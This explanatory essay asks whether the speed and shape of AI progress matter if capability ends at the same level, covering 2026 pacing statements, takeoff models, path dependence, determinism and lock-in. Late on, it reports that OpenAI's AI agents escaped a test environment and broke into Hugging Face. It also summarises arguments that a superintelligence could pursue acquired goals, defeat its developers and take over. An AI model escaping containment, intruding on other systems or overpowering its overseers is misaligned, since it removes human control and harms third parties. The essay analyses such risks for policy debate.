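# Does the path of AI progress matter if it ends at the same level of capability?

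## What it would mean for the path to matter

AI progress can be fast at first and slow later, or the reverse, and still reach the same level of capability. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether the path affects how reliably the resulting systems do what people want, how well governments can handle them, or who holds power.

For years this was mostly an argument among theorists and forecasters, but it became practical in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of those companies, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work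 on preventing risks has time to keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves, without stopping its improvement. It changes the path of progress and delays the final level of capability, but doesn't change that level. The case for pacing therefore depends on whether the path or the delay matters.

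Actual AI progress has meanwhile been speeding up, at least at one company. In November Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate came from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and deserves some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

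### The curve and where it ends

A capability trajectory is a curve showing what the best AI systems can do over time. The endpoint is the level of capability that all the trajectories being compared reach.

Capability is harder to measure than time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses two candidates for the vertical axis. One is an index that merges the results of many tests. The other is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model can compress text after its first stage of training; lower is better. Loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do. Any scale from 0 to 100, like the one in the example below, is used for convenience.

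Two paths reach "the same endpoint" if they lead to AI systems with the same capability. Those systems may still differ in alignment, meaning how far they pursue what their developers or users intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned. The systems may also have different owners and be subject to different laws.

Two levels on the curve come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Neither has a sharp boundary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, defines AGI mainly as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. It also shows that forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median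 forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts of several kinds have moved earlier, so the dates matter less now than the 69-year gap between two milestones that a casual reader might think are the same.

### Three kinds of speed

People often treat three questions about the speed of AI progress as one: when AGI will arrive, how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take, and whether progress will be smooth or come in jumps.

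The step from roughly human level to far beyond it has a name of its own, takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the categories is a small equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

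Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success attracts money and people, and then because the system would pass the "crossover", the point past which its own work drives most of its further improvement. After that point AI builds more capable AI, which speeds up the next round, a process called recursive self-improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth, or faster growth if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The reading guide's author doubts the argument, especially the claim that a project would reach the crossover soon after human level.

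Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic statistics instead of a judgement about intelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, his test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In a slow takeoff, then, AI that falls well short of superintelligence has already transformed the economy, so AI has more impact, and has it sooner, than in a fast takeoff. A takeoff can easily count as slow under this test and still be over within a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

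The economic test would give no warning of a takeoff that killed everyone before it raised growth. Christiano described the fast alternative as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that this misdescribed the fast view. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, with no boom in between. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by measuring takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

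Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, prefers to look at physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself beyond recognition within months, then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate physical work before the feedback loop of self-improvement is complete, and the same change takes years. Many people who worry little about AI expect research to speed up only modestly. Cotra suspects that these different expectations explain much of the disagreement about danger, because many people now expect AGI soon but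 still expect the world to change slowly afterward.

A fast takeoff can also be smooth. Cotra notes that even on the fast view, a chart of what AI systems can do intellectually would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Nor does a late arrival imply a long takeoff. AGI might need an enormous amount of computing power and superintelligence only a little more, in which case the world would wait decades for AGI and then a year for superintelligence. In practice, though, these quantities tend to go together. Cotra expects that if takeoff is slow, AGI will probably also come later.

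Most earlier writing on whether speed is dangerous concerns the length of takeoff. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is typical. It concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely overall to end well, though not unambiguously safer, partly because AI would cause great economic and social change long before it became superhuman. The shape of the whole trajectory is a broader subject that includes the years before AGI and whether people spend them hurrying or waiting.

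### Which events happened, and in what order

If the path matters, the result is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the route taken and not only on where the route ends. People use the term loosely, and in *Path Dependence* (2006) the social scientist Scott Page separates several things they mean when they say that history matters.

In a state-dependent process, the outcome depends only on the present condition. Page imagines a central bank that sets its interest rate by a fixed rule from current inflation. Two different histories that lead to the same inflation therefore lead to the same interest rate. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe "all paths to the same end-point" as "equivalent" in such a process.

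In other processes, the outcome depends on which events happened but not on their order. Page's example is the Polya urn, a standard model in probability. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. At each turn, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After three maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being maroon. That chance is the same whether the brown draw came first or last. The past draws still matter a great deal, because the urn can settle at any ratio of colours, and they determine which one. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", as a reminder that the order can be scrambled.

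Page reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events can matter. Consider an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, where the first draw adds one ball of the drawn colour, the second adds two, the third four, and so on. Drawing maroon, maroon, brown leaves four maroon balls and five brown, while drawing brown, maroon, maroon leaves seven maroon and two brown. Both sequences have two maroon draws and one brown, but the chance of drawing maroon next is 4/9 after the first and 7/9 after the second. Recent draws have the most influence in this urn, but in others early draws do. In Page's Founder urn, the first draw permanently removes the other colour. In the Cascade urn, this happens once the same colour has been drawn three times in a row, after which further draws cannot change the outcome.

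History can affect what happens next year without affecting the long run. Suppose the person drawing from the urn always adds a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw shifts the odds on the next, but the urn drifts towards half and half whatever happened early on. Page connects this to a theorem about processes with a finite number of states. If the rules stay the same and any state can be reached from any other, the long-run distribution of outcomes is unique. Anyone who says that the early years of AI will permanently affect the world therefore has to say which condition fails. The rules might change along the way, there might be too many possible states for the process to settle in any useful time, or some steps might be irreversible.

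Page also concedes that one can make any process state-dependent by defining the "state" to include the entire history. Similarly, if the endpoint of AI progress includes the laws, the owners and the alignment of the systems as well as their capability, then the claim that only the endpoint matters is trivially true. The claim has content only when the endpoint is capability alone.

Early events can have lasting effects through hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause has gone. An iron nail, for example, stays magnetic after someone takes the magnet away. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes the economic version, in which people choose something to suit temporary conditions and the choice outlasts those conditions. A company might drop a safety check to win a race and never bring it back once the race is over. Tiredness among its staff, by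 contrast, would pass after a few quiet months. If all the effects of haste are temporary in this way, and a quiet period follows, then a fast period early on leaves no effects by the time AI reaches the endpoint.

### Three routes from 0 to 100

Three made-up paths, each taking capability from 0 to 100 in ten years, illustrate what the shape of a path can and cannot affect. The early-fast path gains 40 points a year for two years, then 2.5 a year for eight. The late-fast path reverses the order, gaining 2.5 a year for eight years, then 40 a year for two. The steady path gains 10 a year throughout. All three start and finish at the same time, so the arrival date doesn't affect the comparison.

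Now suppose that how fast researchers learn about safety depends on the models available to study. They learn 1 unit a year while capability is below 60 and 5 units a year once it is above 60. The early-fast path passes 60 after 1.5 years, leaving 8.5 years above it, so researchers learn 1.5 × 1 + 8.5 × 5 = 44 units. The steady path passes 60 after six years and yields 6 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 26 units. The late-fast path passes it after nine years and yields 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14 units. If researchers instead learn 3 units a year whatever models they have, the shape of the path makes no difference, because every path yields 30 units.

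Risk can build up in the same way. If each year spent above 60 carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 8.5 such years is 1 − 0.98^8.5, or 15.8%.

| Path | Years below 60 | Years above 60 | Learning at 1, then 5 a year | Learning at 3 a year | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-fast | 1.5 | 8.5 | 44 | 30 | 15.8% |
| Late-fast | 9 | 1 | 14 | 30 | 2.0% |
| Steady | 6 | 4 | 26 | 30 | 7.8% |

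The early-fast path is both the best for learning and the worst for risk because it spends the longest time above 60. Moving that threshold would not change the ranking, since the early-fast curve lies above the other two throughout, but adding an upper limit can. Many people who want to slow AI down have in mind a dangerous range of capability, in which AI could cause a catastrophe but is not yet reliably aligned or governed. If that range runs from 60 to 80, the early-fast and late-fast paths each cross it in half a year, and the steady path takes two years. If it runs from 80 to 100, the early-fast path takes eight years, the late-fast path half a year, and the steady path two years. So describing a policy as "fast early" or "slow late" is not very informative unless the dangerous range is also specified.

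The order of events does not affect any of these sums. Each total is the number of years spent at each level times the yearly rate at that level, added up over all levels. Shuffling the weeks of the ten years would change neither the total learning nor the cumulative risk. Without feedback, the shape of the path matters only through the time spent at each level, which is Page's "phat" dependence.

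Order matters in its own right when something breaks or becomes fixed along the way. Suppose that the safety methods in use when capability passes 60 stay in use permanently, perhaps because a law requires them, or because AI systems built with them do the research from then on. Then only the learning accumulated by that moment counts: 1.5 units on the early-fast path, 9 on the late-fast path and 6 on the steady one. The early-fast path drops from first place to last, though the rates of learning are unchanged, because nearly all of its 44 units come too late to use. This works the same way as the Founder urn, and is a mild case of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

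Breakage has a similar effect, because a catastrophe in year three prevents whatever learning would have happened in years four to ten. And if learning makes each later year safer, learning something in year two protects more years than learning it in year nine.

### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks the outcome is pure luck. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Someone could agree with this and still doubt that speed is among the choices that matter most.

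Five views have serious defenders. The first is that only the endpoint matters, because the decisive problems come with the capability itself, however the world reaches it. The second is that progress should slow down in the dangerous range, to give researchers and governments more time with the systems that can do harm. A related view is that progress should be fast through the harmless levels and slow later, when extra time is most useful. A fourth view is that slowing down at any stage adds more risk than it removes, because other dangers continue in the meantime. The last is that the order of inventions matters more than the speed, so a trajectory should be judged by whether protective technologies arrive before the technologies they protect against.

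Much of the disagreement is about which numbers belong in the table and whether the calculation behind them omits some feedback. Does learning to align AI depend on time, as in the column where every path yields 30, or on having stronger models to study? The example also treats each part of the curve as independent of the one before. Does slowing down now make later progress faster, because unused computing power and ideas accumulate? Can institutions and workers keep up when progress is fast, and if not, do the effects last? Do early leads become lasting power, so that whoever is ahead during one fast year stays ahead?

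## The view that only the endpoint counts

People who hold this view can agree that AI progress might be fast or slow, but they deny that its speed makes a lasting difference. Technological determinists think that physical constraints and competition settle the outcome whatever anyone decides. Others, mostly philosophers, argue that the effects of early choices fade with time. Some of the people most afraid of AI think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, however gradually it arrived. These groups disagree about policy, since some prominent determinists want to speed AI up and the pessimists want to stop it.

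### Technological determinism

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an especially bold statement of determinism, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The paper argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now.

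Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites do, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones. The pattern seems to hold in AI too. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

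People have held back some technologies. The United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, and the world has so far refrained from cloning people. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Cloning is a real exception, but it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but they think people cannot forgo it altogether. So a determinist can accept that pacing would change the curve and still expect the same endpoint.

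Years earlier, Bostrom (2009) had proposed a more careful idea, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. Funding one field may bring its results sooner, but general progress eventually makes the neglected capabilities easy to obtain too. The conjecture would fail if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. It would also fail if people never developed a technology that they could have developed, which is what a permanent ban on superintelligence would aim for.

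If the conjecture is true, different paths of research lead to the same capabilities. The endpoint view starts from this premise, but the premise doesn't show that only the endpoint counts. Bostrom adds that the results may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, people's choices, and chance.

A determinist also has to explain why societies adopt technologies that many of their members dislike. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led a team on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed an explanation in 2015 and described it ten years later in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies, whereas critics of determinism had argued that technology only gives people new options. At first, each group can ignore a new technology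 or use it as it likes. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group, so the result may be one that nobody intended.

Dafoe's main case is Japan, which could go its own way only until a stronger power chose to interfere. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled the country for more than two centuries. By Dafoe's account, their government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but they agree on what followed. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

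Dafoe is not a strict determinist. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that people who study events up close tend to find that individuals and ideas matter, while people who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody controls, and that both can be right. But he thinks claims of path-dependence in technology are "probably overstated", because the route people took was usually the more practical one. He extends the point to AI safety. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Without them, he suggests, the technique might have arrived two years later, once companies needed it to make their products useful. He still considers safety research a very good bet, especially on problems that the market won't solve in time.

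This evidence concerns which technologies people end up with. It shows much less about who controls them or what they are used for, and some of the determinists' own examples suggest that the path matters there. Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had separately developed irrigation, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and standing armies. Two years later Cortés held the Aztec capital, with the help of steel, horses, local allies and smallpox. The two societies had converged remarkably over 10,000 years, but the remaining differences, including some in who had developed a technology first, helped decide which one ruled the other.

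Published replies to the Mechanize essay make related points. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that it leaves out the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together. Luke Drago, a technology entrepreneur, rejects total determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. Keller, who is more of a determinist than most people, still complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the Mechanize essay defends inevitability at length but gives only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence, to the claim that the automated world will be good. That second claim is the important one for whether the path matters.

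### The wash-out argument

Early choices might also make a difference that fades. Dafoe mentions that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war economic paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a country has one of two kinds of government, A or B, and in each generation there is a 10% chance that it switches to the other. If one history starts with A and another starts with B, the chance of finding A in power initially differs between them by 100 percentage points. Each generation multiplies that gap by 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8, so it is 11 points after ten generations and about a tenth of a point after thirty.

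Philosophers call this the wash-out argument, and they mostly use it against longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to their effects on the very distant future. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can justifiably expect any action available now to have more than a negligible good effect a billion years from now. One reason is that an effect that must survive a long series of uncertain steps has almost no chance of surviving them all. Another is that we can't tell which actions are more likely to help than to harm that far ahead. Many people who accept the argument make an exception for human extinction, which is permanent, but Schwitzgebel applies the argument to extinction and nuclear war as well.

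A billion years is a very long horizon for judging AI policy, though, and the wash-out argument supports the endpoint view only for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If a rushed transition to AGI put a tyranny in power for 300 years, its effects might have vanished a million years later, but the people who lived under it would still have had strong reason to prefer another path. Most supporters of pacing are worried about the next few decades.

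### The pessimists' version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a different reason to think that the speed of progress makes no difference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same scores. A superintelligence could act on whichever goals it had acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for nearly all of those goals, people would be an obstacle or a source of raw materials. They add that developers could not fix the problem by trial and error, because the first decisive test would come when the system was already strong enough to defeat them.

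If that is right, building the same system by the same methods over fifteen years instead of five only delays the disaster. In the table of three paths, this is equivalent to assuming that nothing researchers learned from weaker systems helps with the strongest one.

They still want a long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence because their prediction depends on the methods used to build it. More time might let researchers find a different method, perhaps with the help of people made more intelligent by biotechnology. Delay is also valuable on their view because, if everyone dies when superintelligence arrives, each year before then is another year of life for about eight billion people. So the pessimists think that what people know about alignment when they reach the final level of capability matters too, but they don't expect a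 slower version of the present approach to supply that knowledge.

The argument makes the path irrelevant only if the outcome is nearly certain whichever path is taken. If careful work on weaker systems raised the chance of survival from 1% to even 5%, the choice of path would matter a great deal. Critics of the argument therefore mainly have to address whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones.

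### MacAskill's reply

The wash-out argument assumes that societies will keep changing as they have in the past. One can answer it by finding conditions that last once a society has entered them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) base much of *The case for strong longtermism* on choices among such persistent states. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them "attractor states" and notes that people could enter some of them soon. Someone trying to influence the far future would then not need to forecast it in detail.

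Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, develops this into a reply centred on AI. MacAskill accepts that an effect must meet three conditions to escape the wash-out argument. It must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. It must be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it must predictably change how good the future is in expectation, because even a permanent effect gives no guidance if nobody can tell whether it is good.

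MacAskill first argues that the exception for extinction is less clear-cut than it looks. If AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who considers that a lasting disaster already believes that events this century can affect how good future civilisation is, as well as whether it exists. They cannot easily deny that other events could also have a lasting effect on its quality.

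Such an event is usually called lock-in, a term that is difficult to define precisely. Defining it as a state that nobody can leave excludes rulers who could change their policies but never will, while defining it as any state that is likely to persist excludes a society that keeps changing along a course set early on. Forethought therefore uses a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if how it will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay the same. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which of the two had won could still shape everything that followed.

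Most regimes in history have fallen. MacAskill argues that this is because past rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. AI could remove all of these limits, which is a reason to expect lock-in now.

The AGI-based institution is the most detailed of MacAskill's mechanisms. A dominant power writes a constitution and aligns an AGI to enforce it. The power gives this AGI control of the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single attack can destroy it. As working versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still pursue the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the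 US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty with each other in much the same way.

Other mechanisms are simpler. People who stopped ageing, or who copied their minds onto computers, could keep power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If most future minds are AI systems, their designers can choose what those minds want. A ruler whose subjects sincerely approve of the regime doesn't need to spy on them. People might also modify themselves so that they could never doubt a religion or a political party.

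Forethought says the remaining mechanisms work by removing sources of disruption. A single world power would have no rival to pressure it. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no upheavals from new inventions. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first might hold them forever.

A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The model with two kinds of government shows why it could work. If the chance of a switch starts at 10% but halves in every generation, the gap between the two histories never shrinks below about 65 points. But the risk has to fall quickly. If it falls only to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its initial value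 in successive generations, and so on, the gap is still about 22 points after a thousand generations but eventually shrinks to nothing.

Schwitzgebel's point about compounding challenges this step. An institution with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in each millennium would have less than a one in 10^434 chance of lasting a billion years, since 0.999 would be multiplied by itself a million times. MacAskill's argument needs the risk of failure to keep falling, and the mechanisms make that plausible but don't prove it.

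History also gives limited support to the idea that values can be locked in permanently. Forethought lists rulers who tried to entrench an ideology, including Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years later. These cases show that people often try to lock in their values, and some attempts worked. A 13th-century crusade helped wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and England stayed Protestant after Elizabeth. But Mary's restoration of Catholicism barely outlived her, and even several centuries is a short time on the scale MacAskill has in mind. The case for permanence therefore rests almost entirely on future technology, and the AGI-based institution requires reliable alignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods cannot achieve.

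MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects events this century to settle roughly a third of what is now uncertain. Standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, would fall by only about 18%. A change of this size would be large for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

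### From lock-in to speed

Someone could accept every one of these mechanisms and still hold that only the endpoint counts. Any path that reaches superintelligence is likely to make long lifespans, designed minds and AGI-based institutions possible. Lock-in would then be one more consequence of the endpoint. For speed to matter, the shape of the path must change the chance that lock-in occurs, or change what it preserves. In symbols, if *i* stands for each possible long-run outcome, including those without lock-in:

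expected value of a path = Σ (chance of outcome *i* on that path × value of outcome *i*)

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, a good constitution worth 100 and a bad one worth 0, and one of them will become permanent. If the chance of the good one is 50% on every path, then every path is worth 50, and speed doesn't matter even though the stakes are very high. If a slower approach to AGI gave people time to improve the constitution and raised that chance to 60%, the slower path would be worth 60. Speed therefore matters here only if it changes the chance of a good constitution, and the estimate of one third is not evidence either way.

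Forethought gives some reasons to think that very rapid progress would be dangerous. Governments would face new weapons and destabilising ideas in quick succession, and would have strong incentives to build surveillance systems to contain them. Those systems could later keep the same people in power. A small lead could also grow into a decisive advantage if progress kept accelerating. But slow progress has dangers too. If rulers can secure their power well enough to last until the technology for permanent control exists, a slower path gives them more years to do so.

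So the premise may be true, but lock-in alone doesn't establish it or show which speed is better. However, most of these mechanisms need AI at or above human level, so the pace of progress around that level could affect what becomes permanent, even if the pace through much weaker systems had no lasting effect.

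## The view that progress should slow down in the dangerous range

Most ways to lock in a future require AI at about human level or above, which is also the range where many researchers want progress to slow down. They expect superintelligence eventually, but think a great deal depends on how long people get to work with systems that are already dangerous but still controllable. The idea began as an argument among a few theorists, and during 2026 executives and employees of the leading AI companies turned it into a political programme.

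### The case for a slow takeoff

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two researchers at Oxford, made the case for a slow takeoff in 2014. They had noticed that people often argued about whether takeoff would be slow, but much less about whether a slow takeoff would be better. One reason to hope for one was that safety researchers working years in advance don't know what form advanced AI will take, so much of their work may not apply. If takeoff lasted years or decades, researchers could see the kind of system they had to make safe, and their work might become several times as valuable.

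Many more people would also work on safety. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that once the danger looked close, support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work could grow perhaps hundreds of times over. They also thought a slow takeoff would give competitors time to catch up, so power would probably stay spread among several groups and the failure of any one system would matter less. They were less sure how to judge this effect.

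They advise people who can influence the speed of takeoff to try to make it slow, but they advise researchers choosing a technical problem to prepare for a fast one. More people would work on safety in a slow takeoff, so each extra researcher would add proportionally less. If 100 people would work on safety in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, an extra researcher would add 1% to the effort in the fast case and 0.01% in the slow one.

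Safety researchers had opposed AI modelled closely on the brain because it would be hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that it might still be preferable, because a system so hard to understand might also be slow to improve itself.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether a slow takeoff was desirable. In 2018 Christiano argued that people should expect one, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a worse version of AGI would still be extremely useful. If he is right, people will probably get warnings from weaker systems first. The online essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* predicts that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems will appear early in ordinary products, and companies will work on them for commercial reasons. People who worry about extinction could then look ahead for the problems that companies would miss. In a fast takeoff,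 the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does today, and those people have to do most of the work themselves.

A gradual path also lets each generation of AI help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. A sudden jump could produce a system far too advanced for the previous generation to check.

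A gradual path replaces one large leap with many small steps, all of which have to work. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Small steps are safer only if shrinking each step reduces its risk enough to more than offset the extra steps. The argument for a gradual path also assumes that people respond to warnings, and that a problem fixed in a weak system stays fixed in a strong one, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

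### Gradual steps on a fast calendar

A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still dangerously steep. Davidson's model has no sudden jump, yet takeoff from 20% automation to full automation lasts only about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

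Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on this kind of gradual progress. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. A developer can then test its safeguards on each model and plan for the next few increases in scale, without having to defend against an arbitrarily powerful system. Surprises are tolerable if they are rare, affect only a narrow skill, and don't take a model in a single step from failing at a task to doing it reliably.

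Their evidence is reasonably good for the recent past. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Scores on broad tests are roughly predictable, although the error can reach 20 percentage points when researchers extrapolate across a tenfold increase in computing power. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model's accuracy on a task jumped from chance to more than 90%. One was GPT-3's performance on mathematical word problems, and even that jump came with a more than tenfold increase in training computation.

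The continuity assumption sets no limit on how fast capability rises in calendar time, as Shah and colleagues state. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort can multiply within months, and a very steep rise in capability would still count as continuous. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power, which combines more and better chips with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that needs to recheck its safeguards after each tenfold increase has about a year for each check. If automated research raised growth to tenfold a month, the developer would have about a month, though progress would be just as continuous as before.

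Google DeepMind's answer is to have AI do more of the safety work, so that the labour behind each check keeps up. That could help with writing tests or searching for flaws, if people can trust the systems doing it. It helps much less with things that take time however much labour is available, such as watching how a model behaves over months of ordinary use, or passing a law. So continuous progress still lets people practise on weaker systems, but it doesn't give them the years that Cotton-Barratt and Ord were counting on.

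### From argument to programme

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026, does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers the letter's wording its main achievement, because people could sign it while disagreeing about whether a slowdown was needed yet.

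The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Willison later counted 1,324 names. But Mowshowitz quotes a tally from the day of publication in which the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The letter therefore shows that many senior people are worried, but it is weak evidence of what the typical AI researcher wants.

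In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, about 35% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress over the next five years were slower than the current pace, while 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one. Those answers are three years old, and they concern progress in general. Someone who wanted AI to speed up in 2023 might still want it to slow down near the dangerous range.

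A frightening but limited incident changed some prominent people's minds, much as the case for a slow takeoff predicts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, then said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

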